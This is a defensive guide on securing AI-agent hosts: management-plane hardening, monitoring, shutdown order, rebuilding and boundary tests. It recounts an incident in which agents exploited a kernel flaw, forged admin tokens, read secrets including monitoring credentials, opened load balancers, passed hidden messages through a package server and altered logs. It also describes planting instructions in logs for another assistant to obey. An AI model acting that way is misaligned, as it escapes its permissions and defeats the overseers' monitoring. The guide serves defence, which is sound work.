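CrowdStrike combines most of these controls for agents that practise hacking, and it lists the weaknesses of several layers openly.

| Layer | What it does | Weakness CrowdStrike states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Network | Denies outgoing traffic by default and sends the rest through inspecting proxies | None specific |
| 2. Virtual machine | Gives each harness its own disposable machine | None specific |
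| 3. Containers | Separate untrusted code from the harness and limit its system calls | None specific |
| 4. Process limits | Restrict the agent to listed files and destinations, and add its credentials by proxy | A kernel exploit can defeat them |
| 5. Tool checks | Permit only named tools and inspect their inputs | They don't see shell commands |
| 6. Command checks | Allow, log or block each shell command, or ask a person | New wording can evade the patterns, and people may approve without thinking |
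| 7. Ceilings | Limit time, spending and number of requests | They limit volume, whatever the intent |

The first four layers apply however the agent acts. The tool and command checks each cover one channel, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that an unanticipated channel would bypass both. OpenAI's agents found one when they used a package server as a message board. CrowdStrike's command checks would make that harder because installing a system package requires a person's approval, and the request fails if nobody answers. The approval requirement suits supervised experiments better than a coding agent that installs packages overnight.

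CrowdStrike's network layer still permits connections to the model's API, so its description of sending data out as "impossible" at that layer is too strong. The attack on Cowork sent files out through that kind of connection. Whether CrowdStrike's setup would stop the same attack depends on whether its proxies reject a key that someone else supplied.

The layers may also not be fully independent. The fourth layer runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that exploits the guest's kernel could defeat that layer's process limits, proxy and log together. It could also obtain any credentials in the proxy, and the network layer would then be the main limit on where it could send them. Moving the credential proxy and its log to another machine would fix much of this.

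Few companies will build all seven layers. The network and the virtual machine are the best places to start, because they restrict an agent even when it does something nobody predicted. Command checks can come later, mainly to catch accidents.

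## Protecting admin consoles and management planes

Firewalls and virtual machines restrict an agent only as long as nobody changes their settings. Administrators change them through consoles and programming interfaces, together called the management plane. An intruder who gets into one of these can open the firewall or copy the virtual machine's disk without finding a flaw in either. This works because administrators are "trusted enough to overcome security controls", as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts it in *Protecting how you administer cloud services*.

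### What each console controls

An agent host typically depends on several consoles, and each of them can override protections elsewhere.

| Console | What an intruder gains | Where it should be reachable from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervisor manager | Every guest's disk and memory, and the power to copy or delete guests | Administrators' workstations, over a network that no guest can reach |
| Kubernetes interface | Every container in the cluster, and usually root on its machines | Administrators' workstations and the cluster's own machines, but not the agents' containers |
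| Cloud permissions | The power to create accounts, servers and network routes, and to grant further rights | Administrators' workstations |
| Secrets store | The keys to every system it serves | The credential proxy, for the few keys it needs; administrators for the rest |
| Build system | A way to run code on every server that installs its output | Developers, to submit code; administrators, to change the pipeline |
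| Device management | The power to install software on every managed laptop, or wipe it | Administrators' workstations; the laptops only need to check in |
| Agent platform's gateway | The power to instruct every agent, with all of its access | Employees, to assign tasks; administrators, to change tools and permissions |

Several admin consoles serve ordinary users and administrators at the same address, so a firewall cannot separate the two groups. The company has to separate them by account, and ideally put the administrative functions at a different address. Physical servers also have a small management chip with its own network connection. The chip can restart or reinstall the server even when the operating system is off, and companies easily forget it because it doesn't appear in the hypervisor manager.

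Kubernetes is easy to expose by accident because, by default, it gives every container a token for its own interface. According to OpenAI, an agent used one of these tokens from a compromised Hugging Face server to read the credential of a tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. The agent could then list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Administrators should turn off the default token for containers that run agents.

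Device management deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it often covers the administrators' own computers. An intruder who can install software on every laptop can take over the one an administrator uses to control the hypervisor. Administrators' workstations therefore need a separate device management system, or at least separate administrators within the shared one.

*Security Standard* (2026), which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions applies to its staff and suppliers, ranks administrative access in four tiers. Tier 0 covers the root of trust, such as the main account that controls everyone else's permissions in a cloud service. Tier 1 covers control of several critical services, tier 2 covers a small number of components, and tier 3 covers tightly limited actions such as resetting a user's password. A hypervisor manager for a large group of agent hosts probably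 belongs in tier 1, or in tier 0 if the company's identity servers run on the same hypervisors.

DWP also puts the ability to release new code to a live service in tier 3, if the person can only trigger a predefined action. That is reasonable for someone who only triggers the release, but not for an agent that also writes the code.

### Attacks on hypervisor managers

Criminals were attacking these consoles before AI agents became common. In July 2025, Google's threat researchers described how the group Scattered Spider attacked companies through VMware's hypervisor software without exploiting a software flaw. The group phoned a company's help desk, posing as an employee, and persuaded staff to reset a password. It then identified someone who managed the hypervisors and had that person's password reset the same way. From the hypervisor management console, the attackers could shut down the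 virtual machine that ran the domain controller, attach its disk to another machine and copy the company's account database. Security software inside the virtual machines could not detect any of this.

Microsoft had reported a related flaw in VMware's ESXi hypervisor a year earlier. If a company had connected ESXi to its Windows directory, anyone with enough rights in that directory could become a full administrator of the hypervisor. Ransomware groups used this to encrypt whole sets of virtual machines at once. VMware's owner released a fix, but hypervisors that were not connected to the corporate directory were never exposed. For the same reason, agent hosts and their hypervisors should not be connected to that directory either.

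DWP has seen attackers take a growing interest in tricking support staff. Its standard forbids lower-tier accounts from resetting the credentials of higher-tier ones, so a help desk worker cannot hand over a hypervisor administrator's account even if a caller deceives them. When someone requests a privileged change by phone, video or chat, the standard also requires confirmation through a second channel that staff can verify cryptographically, because attackers can now fake voices and faces.

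DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC has seen attackers consistently target exposed cloud management interfaces, often through insecure settings.

### OpenAI's agents on 19 July

On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI reached several of these consoles. OpenAI describes two test runs and treats the events as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

In one run, agents noticed that the Linux kernel on their machine had a publicly known flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They adapted an existing exploit and gained root on a worker node, one of the machines that run a cluster's containers. In the other run, agents based on a different unreleased model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache, which required no login to read. They used the key to create administrator tokens for the server.

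Agents became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's cloud, though the company's account doesn't make clear which run went this far. They also obtained tokens for the company's secrets store, cloud permissions service and build system. They used these credentials to create load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to internal machines. This may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to outside traffic.

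Patching promptly would probably have closed the route through the kernel, but it would not have stopped the agents with the signing key, because their tokens were valid. Rebuilding a server doesn't help for long if agents can leave keys for each other on the new one. OpenAI had rebuilt the package server only two weeks earlier.

The load balancers are the most important detail for anyone designing an agent host, because an outgoing firewall can work perfectly while someone with cloud permissions adds a new way in. A workload must therefore be unable to change its own network boundary, whether with its initial rights or with credentials it finds later. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and began blocking the creation of internet-facing load balancers in its research environment.

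An administrator can check for this problem by listing every credential that someone with root on the agent host could read, then looking up what each one allows them to create or change. The check has to include any further credentials that those on the list can be used to obtain. For example, a token that can only read the secrets store also gives access to the cloud account if the store holds a key to that account.

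A company should also set the rule against new public connections at the organisation level, above the account that the agents use. The large cloud providers offer organisation-wide limits that the administrator of a single account cannot lift. With the rule set there, an agent that took over the research account still could not open it to the internet.

The NCSC's interim advice on agents recommends separating the machines that run agents from their supporting infrastructure and from the systems that run the model (summarised in August in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). If all three share a cluster, an administrator of that cluster controls them all.

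### When the management network bypasses the layers

Companies often build several layers of defence for ordinary traffic and then connect every management interface to a single network. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* calls this a management bypass. An intruder on the management network can go straight to the most sensitive system. NCSC recommends giving management traffic similar layers, with different credentials for each.

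The same paper, published in 2019, argues against placing two firewalls in a row to enforce the same rules. It points out that attackers tend to exploit a firewall's management interface, not the part that inspects packets, and that an attack that needs two unknown flaws is beyond the threat most systems face. The point about management interfaces still holds, so two firewalls add little if one console controls both. The argument about unknown flaws is much less convincing after Trail of Bits' test, so two independent network controls are still worthwhile for an agent host.

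### Administering from a cleaner machine

The clean source principle also covers the device an administrator works from. NCSC calls administering a system from a less trustworthy device "browse-up", and recommends "browse-down", where the device is more trustworthy than the system. It counts any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted, which includes nearly every office laptop.

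A second login factor doesn't make such a laptop safe, because malware can take over the session after the administrator logs in.

The usual way to protect admin consoles and management planes is to access them from a privileged access workstation, a computer used only for administration. NCSC published principles for these workstations in 2025, and DWP has made them the default for tiers 0 and 1. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says they should have no email or internet access and should connect only to the systems they manage and to services such as an internal patch server. Because cloud consoles are websites, the Centre allows access to the specific addresses an administrator needs.

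A physically separate computer is the strongest option. If a company prefers virtual desktops, the Australian guidance ranks three arrangements:

1. Both the administrative desktop and the everyday desktop run remotely, and the person uses a simple terminal to reach them.
2. The administrative workstation is a physical computer, and the everyday desktop runs remotely.
3. The everyday laptop is the physical computer, and the administrative desktop runs remotely.

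The third arrangement is the weakest because malware on an administrator's laptop can record what they type into the remote desktop. It is also the most tempting, since nobody has to give up a laptop.

NCSC also suggested doing riskier work in a virtual machine on the administrator's own device. That was sound advice for email in 2019, but an agent should run on a different physical machine from the one that controls everything else.

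For a company with three administrators, this means three extra laptops and some daily annoyance. A developer who manages a single agent on a spare PC could reasonably do less, as long as the developer's account on that PC controls nothing else.

### The agent host can attack its administrator

Even when administration runs in the right direction, from the workstation to the agent host, the host sends information back. If an agent has taken over the host, an attacker may control all of that information.

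- Passwords and keys. Someone with root on the host can record whatever an administrator types there. Windows logins can also leave password data in memory that attackers reuse on other machines. The Australian guidance warns that this works especially well where many machines share one administrator password. Each agent host therefore needs its own administrative credential, which no other system accepts. Administrators should also turn off SSH agent forwarding, which lets a remote machine use their keys while they are connected.
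- Terminal output. Terminal programs obey invisible control codes in text, which can move the cursor, hide lines or, in some programs, change the clipboard. A malicious file can therefore look harmless when displayed. A viewer that prints the control codes as visible characters prevents most of this.
- The screen. A remote desktop has the same risks as a virtual machine's display, such as fake password prompts. Clipboard and drive sharing should be off here too.
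- Files. An administrator should open logs and reports as plain text in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials.
- AI assistants. Administrators increasingly ask a language model to explain an error log. A hijacked agent can write instructions into that log, and an assistant that runs with the administrator's access may follow them. An assistant that reads logs from an agent host should have no tools that can change anything.

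The last problem is easy to overlook, because an administrator can do everything else correctly and still pass the attack to a more powerful agent. It is also a good reason to log in to agent hosts rarely. Administrators can answer most routine questions without logging in if the host sends its logs to another machine, and replacing a faulty host is usually safer than repairing it by hand.

### Jump servers

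Many companies make administrators connect through a jump server, a hardened machine that stands between their workstations and the systems they manage. According to the Australian guidance, all administrative connections then come from one place, so any that come from elsewhere look suspicious, and the company can require a second login factor at a single point.

A jump server has to accept connections from one zone and make connections into another, so it links the two. If office laptops can reach it and it can reach both the agent hosts and the production servers, an intruder may be able to move between all three.

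NCSC calls it a misconception that a jump server can add trust to a session from an untrusted device. The server can record the session, but it cannot distinguish the administrator's commands from those sent by malware on the device. Administrators therefore still need a clean workstation when they use a jump server.

DWP's rules are slightly less strict. They require jump servers for tiers 2 and 3 and make privileged workstations the default only for higher tiers. They also let staff open web consoles for the lower tiers from managed devices without a jump server. Skipping the jump server is reasonable for password resets, but an agent host with valuable credentials needs both a clean workstation and a jump server.

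Agent hosts should have their own jump server, with credentials that no other zone accepts. It should accept connections only from registered administrative workstations and have no internet access. The agent hosts should not be able to open connections to it. Microsoft's *Use jump servers* suggests giving each administrator a separate virtual machine on the jump server and shutting that machine down after the task, which leaves an intruder fewer open sessions to steal.

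### Access that expires

Administrators often hold their rights permanently, even if they use them for only a few hours a week. With just-in-time access, an administrator asks for the rights to do one task, someone approves the request, and the system issues a credential that soon expires. DWP requires this wherever it is technically feasible.

Suppose an administrator needs access to the agent hosts for three hours a week. A thief who steals a permanent credential can use it for all 168 hours. Granting access only for each task reduces that to three hours, about 2% of the time. The NCSC suggests tying a supplier's remote access to an open support ticket, which also limits what the supplier can reach.

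Britain's Cabinet Office caps privileged sessions at 12 hours. That suits a person's working day but is far too long for an agent, as the speed of the attack on Hugging Face showed. An agent's credential should last only as long as its task, often a few minutes.

Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who is already on the administrator's workstation and can wait for the next approved session. They also don't help if someone steals the key that signs them. OpenAI's agents could make new administrator tokens at any time, so it would not have mattered how quickly each one expired. Signing keys belong on separate, tightly restricted hardware, and DWP puts the offline systems that generate such keys in tier 0.

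A company also needs a way into its admin consoles when the approval system is down. Most keep an emergency account for this, known as a break-glass account. Its credentials should be stored offline, and any use of it should alert several people.

### Agents that administer infrastructure

Some companies want an agent to operate these consoles, for example to install patches or add servers when a website gets busy. In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of this work. DWP permits agents with approval, provided that every use is logged, monitored and traceable to a named person and a unique agent identity.

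The agencies give the example of a company that grants an update agent broad write access to its devices. An employee outside the IT team asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights uses a program with many.

A narrow interface would prevent the agent from deleting firewall logs, however the request is worded. Instead of a command line or a cloud key, the agent gets a short list of operations, such as "install approved patch X on group Y", that doesn't include deleting logs. A separate service holds the credentials, checks each request and carries it out. On every request, it also checks whether the person who asked has permission, since permissions can change during a long job. Adding an operation such as "run this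 script" to the list would remove this protection.

The agent also needs a separate account for each environment, so that a malicious log entry in the test system cannot lead to a change in production. It is safer still to run a separate agent for each, with no shared memory. For a website, the permissions might look like this:

| Operation | Test environment | Production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart a service | Allow | Allow, a few times an hour |
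| Add or remove servers | Allow within fixed limits | Allow within narrower limits |
| Install an approved patch | Allow | Allow on one small group; a person releases it to the rest |
| Change network rules, permissions or public addresses | One person approves | Two people approve |
| Delete backups or logs | Not available | Not available |
| Change the agent's own host, tools or account | Not available | Not available |

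Network changes need approval even in the test environment, because OpenAI's agents created their load balancers from a research system. The agencies also want a person to approve network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. They say that the operator must decide which actions need approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges.

The reviewer should approve the exact change rather than the agent's description of it. The service can calculate which rules would differ, show the reviewer that list and apply only that list. If the agent alters the request afterwards, the approval no longer counts. Reviewers should also receive few enough requests to read each one properly, given how readily people approved Claude Code's prompts.

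The agencies suggest having several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes. This may catch accidental errors, but it is a weak defence against an attacker, because a second agent that reads the same malicious log can follow the same instructions.

Some risk remains even with these protections. An agent can cause an outage with permitted operations, such as removing servers just before a busy period or restarting a database at the wrong moment. The service behind the interface is also a target, like any credential proxy. Refusing to use an agent also carries risk, because one that installs patches within hours could close security holes that a busy team would leave open for weeks.

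The agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. A company can start by having the agent propose changes that an administrator applies by hand, and keep a record of every proposal the administrator rejects or corrects. If the administrator approves hundreds of restart requests without correcting any, the company can reasonably automate restarts. That record doesn't show how the agent would behave under attack, so the company should keep the limits in the interface.

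## Monitoring, shutting down and rebuilding an agent host

Someone also has to notice when an agent gets past its limits, and isolation makes this harder. Companies usually monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records programs, file changes and connections and flags suspicious ones. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the EDR out, so the EDR could detect only a single hypervisor process on the laptop, not what was happening inside it.

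Anthropic lets administrators fetch Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The delay matters because once hidden instructions have made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, which does not look suspicious. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this is slower and sometimes misses an attack.

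### Where to watch from

An operator can put a sensor inside the guest, export the guest's logs, or watch from outside. Each position has a different blind spot.

| Position | What it records well | What it misses | What an agent with root in the guest can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor in the guest | Programs, files and commands | Little, while it works | Switch it off or feed it false data |
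| Logs exported from the guest | Tool calls and application events | Anything the software doesn't log | Falsify new entries, but not copies already sent |
| Hypervisor | Crashes, processor use and disk activity | Which program did what, and why | Very little without an escape |
| Network and proxies | Destinations, data volumes and, with decryption, requests | Everything that stays inside the guest | Disguise its traffic, but not erase the record |
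| Cloud and identity logs | Each use of a credential, from any machine | Services that keep no logs | Nothing, unless it gains rights over the logs |

A sensor inside the guest virtual machine gives the most detail, so it is worth having even though a capable agent can disable it. If the sensor stops reporting, the operator should treat that as an alarm. The sensor's credential should only allow it to send data, because an agent may find the credential. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring sensors.

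Microsoft suggests searching EDR records for agent programs that start command shells, run download tools or open listening ports. Coding agents routinely start shells, so that search alone would produce too many alerts for an analyst to review. It becomes useful when the analyst starts with the cases Microsoft prioritizes, such as a shell that then accesses a password store or contacts an unusual destination.

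Records kept outside the guest are harder to falsify, but they can still be difficult to interpret. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that network flow logs, which record connections and the amount of data moved, ruled out bulk copying from an internal database. But the agents had encoded much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest after they recovered the encoding key. An operator who keeps only summaries of the traffic could not recover secrets this way.

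### Records the agent must not be able to change

The operator should keep these records on a separate machine, under an account that neither the agent nor its host can use:

- the model's requests and replies, as the model proxy received them;
- network connections, and what each proxy allowed or blocked;
- every credential issued to the agent, and every use of it;
- human approvals, with the approver's name and the exact change;
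- changes to the host, the hypervisor and the management plane.

CrowdStrike chains its log entries together so that later edits can be detected, and keeps the log in a supervising process that the agent can't modify. An intruder who takes over the whole machine could still delete the log or build a new chain. Copying each entry to another machine within seconds, as Airlock does with its external ledger, prevents this.

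Even an intact transcript may be wrong, because it records what a tool returned and the agent may have tampered with the tool. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed from the July incident, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but an investigator can check transcripts against network and host records instead of relying on either.

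### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's technical report gives unusually exact times for its alerts and responses, so readers can tell which signals were missing and which ones people misread.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
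| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | None |
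| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests | Staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |

Responders misread the June alert. They already knew that agents were using the package server to pass messages and move through the network, so a better sensor would have helped little. They needed a rule for when to shut down. Two days after the alert, agents gained a lasting way to run commands on that server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

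In July, staff treated the outage as the compromise of one server. They repaired the server well, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. There seems to have been no warning signal for the next five days. OpenAI had used software to read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs like these.

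On 19 July staff responded slowly to a good alert. Agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and staff began stopping runs nearly three hours after that. OpenAI still didn't know that it was behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

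Hugging Face misread signals too. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the company's AI-based security software connected the signals but underrated them and did not page anyone. noze's summary of the same timeline says that nobody connected the signals in time. Because several layers had produced alerts, both accounts attribute the failure to how the company ranked them. Elastic says its existing rules check for the behaviours involved. Elastic sells detection software and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the evidence.

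All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected its response, but whoever is on call on weekends should have the authority to stop an agent without finding a manager first.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI aims for its reasoning monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The June alert was plainly not false, so this rule would have stopped that run. If the rule had also covered the security tool's alert on 19 July, the pause would have come before agents read the secrets.

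OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It is adding sensors on hosts, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that check whether the controls still work. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research environments and extended monitoring.

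OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company that rents a model may not receive its full reasoning, and would then have to monitor tool calls and network traffic instead.

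Pausing an agent host at any suspected problem causes less downtime than one might expect. Five false alarms a week, each stopping the host for an hour, would take up about 3% of its time.

### Shutting down in the right order

Switching off a hijacked agent's machine doesn't revoke any credentials the agent has stolen. A service that receives a valid key can't detect that the machine it was issued to is gone. Turning off the first agent's machine would not have disabled Hugging Face's stolen VPN key, or the credentials that agents had posted where hundreds of others could read them.

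An administrator should work from a clean workstation, with credentials that were never on the host, in this order:

1. Cut the network from outside the guest. Block the host at the firewall and close existing connections too, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new ones. Include the package server and any other shared service. This also separates the agent from its model, though programs it has already started keep running. If the harness runs elsewhere, stop it there.
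2. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them. Cover everything the host could read, anything those keys could obtain, and any accounts the agent created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts made by models. If a signing key may have leaked, replace that too.
3. Preserve a snapshot. Have the hypervisor save the guest's memory as well as its disk, because running programs and encryption keys disappear when the power goes off. The snapshot may contain live secrets and malicious code, so store it encrypted and never start it with a network connection.
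4. Stop the machine and whatever would restart it. A scheduler may replace a stopped job within seconds. OpenAI had to block ExploitGym from launching at all.

Two people can do the first two steps at the same time. If the agent is destroying files, the administrator should pause the guest first, which freezes it with its memory intact.

The team also needs a way to analyse what it has saved. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

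### Disposable hosts

Cleaning a compromised machine requires finding every change the intruder made. Replacing the machine is usually quicker and safer, which is why Microsoft advises having a rebuild plan before running OpenClaw.

A disposable host starts from a known image that the agent can't alter, runs for a limited time and keeps nothing when it shuts down. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, for example, the container's files last for only one session. CrowdStrike's virtual machines can be inspected and returned to an earlier snapshot, but restoring a snapshot removes a compromise only if the snapshot predates it.

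The operator should rebuild on suspicion, without waiting for proof. If a rebuild takes ten minutes and loses one unfinished job, investigating whether it is necessary will often take more time. But the rebuilt machine will have the same flaws as the old one unless someone changes the image or the machine's connections.

A new machine can also load the old problem back in from somewhere else:

| What survives | How it causes trouble | What to do |
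| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent memory and saved instructions | The agent reads planted instructions at every start | Start empty, or restore only entries a person has read |
| Mounted files and project settings | They may contain instructions or code that runs on opening | Restore a copy from before the incident |
| Caches and package mirrors | They can return altered software or leftover keys | Delete them and fetch again from the original source |
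| Tokens and app permissions | They work from any machine | Revoke them and review what each app may do |
| Schedules and approved tools | They restart the attacker's task | Recreate them from a written list |

Caches are easy to forget when rebuilding a host. In July, an OpenAI agent replaced a trusted container image in the package server's cache with its own image. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the agent's image, but a new container could have started with the agent's code inside.

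According to Microsoft, a backup of OpenClaw's `.openclaw/workspace/` directory saves the agent's working state without its credentials. A backup of the whole `.openclaw/` directory includes the credentials, so the smaller backup is the better choice, though it can still contain planted instructions.

If a company trains its own models, a problem can also persist in the model. The agents that built the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first was in use. OpenAI later locked away the weights of that whole model family. A business that only rents a model doesn't have this problem unless it trains the model further on its agents' logs.

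### When to rebuild the physical host

Replacing the guest is enough only if the agent stayed inside it. The operator should also rebuild the physical host if it shows signs of an escape, such as an unknown process, a changed file outside the shared folder or a use of the host's own credentials. An unexplained crash is also a reason to suspect an escape, because Trail of Bits' agent often froze its host while looking for a way out. The same is true if a hijacked agent had root in its guest while the host lacked a fix for a known escape.

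Every other guest on that machine and every key the host held then become suspect. OpenAI reinstalled the worker machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its core clusters from scratch and replaced credentials even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace firmware. If an intruder had root on the host, or the guest controlled a physical graphics card, the operator should reinstall the firmware from the maker's copy. For a host with access to critical systems, retiring the machine may be simpler.

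### Testing the boundaries

CrowdStrike runs automated tests of its controls, and OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes can combine over days or weeks to create gaps. An operator can run a short set of tests after every change and at least once a month. The tests should run as root in the guest, since a hijacked agent may gain root access there.

1. Network. Run the connection checks that precede each job, and try to reach the internet through every shared service. All attempts should fail and appear in the outside log.
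2. Files. Try to read and write outside the shared folder, including through a symbolic link. Both should fail.
3. Permissions. Use the agent's credentials to request a public address, a new firewall rule and a new account. The service should refuse all three.
4. Records. Switch off the guest's sensor and delete its local logs. The outside copies should remain, and someone should receive an alert about the silence.
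5. Decoy. Use a decoy key from the guest, and time how long it takes for a person to respond.
6. Shutdown. Start a harmless job with a background program, then carry out the four steps. Afterwards, try the revoked keys from another machine.
7. Rebuild. Leave a harmless marker in the agent's memory, the project folder and the package cache. After the rebuild, none should remain.

A broken test can look like a pass, because a script that can't connect to anything will also report that the internet is blocked. Each connection attempt that should fail needs a matching one that should succeed, such as a connection to the permitted model proxy. To look for unknown flaws, the operator also needs to have a capable agent try to escape, on a separate machine with nothing valuable within reach.
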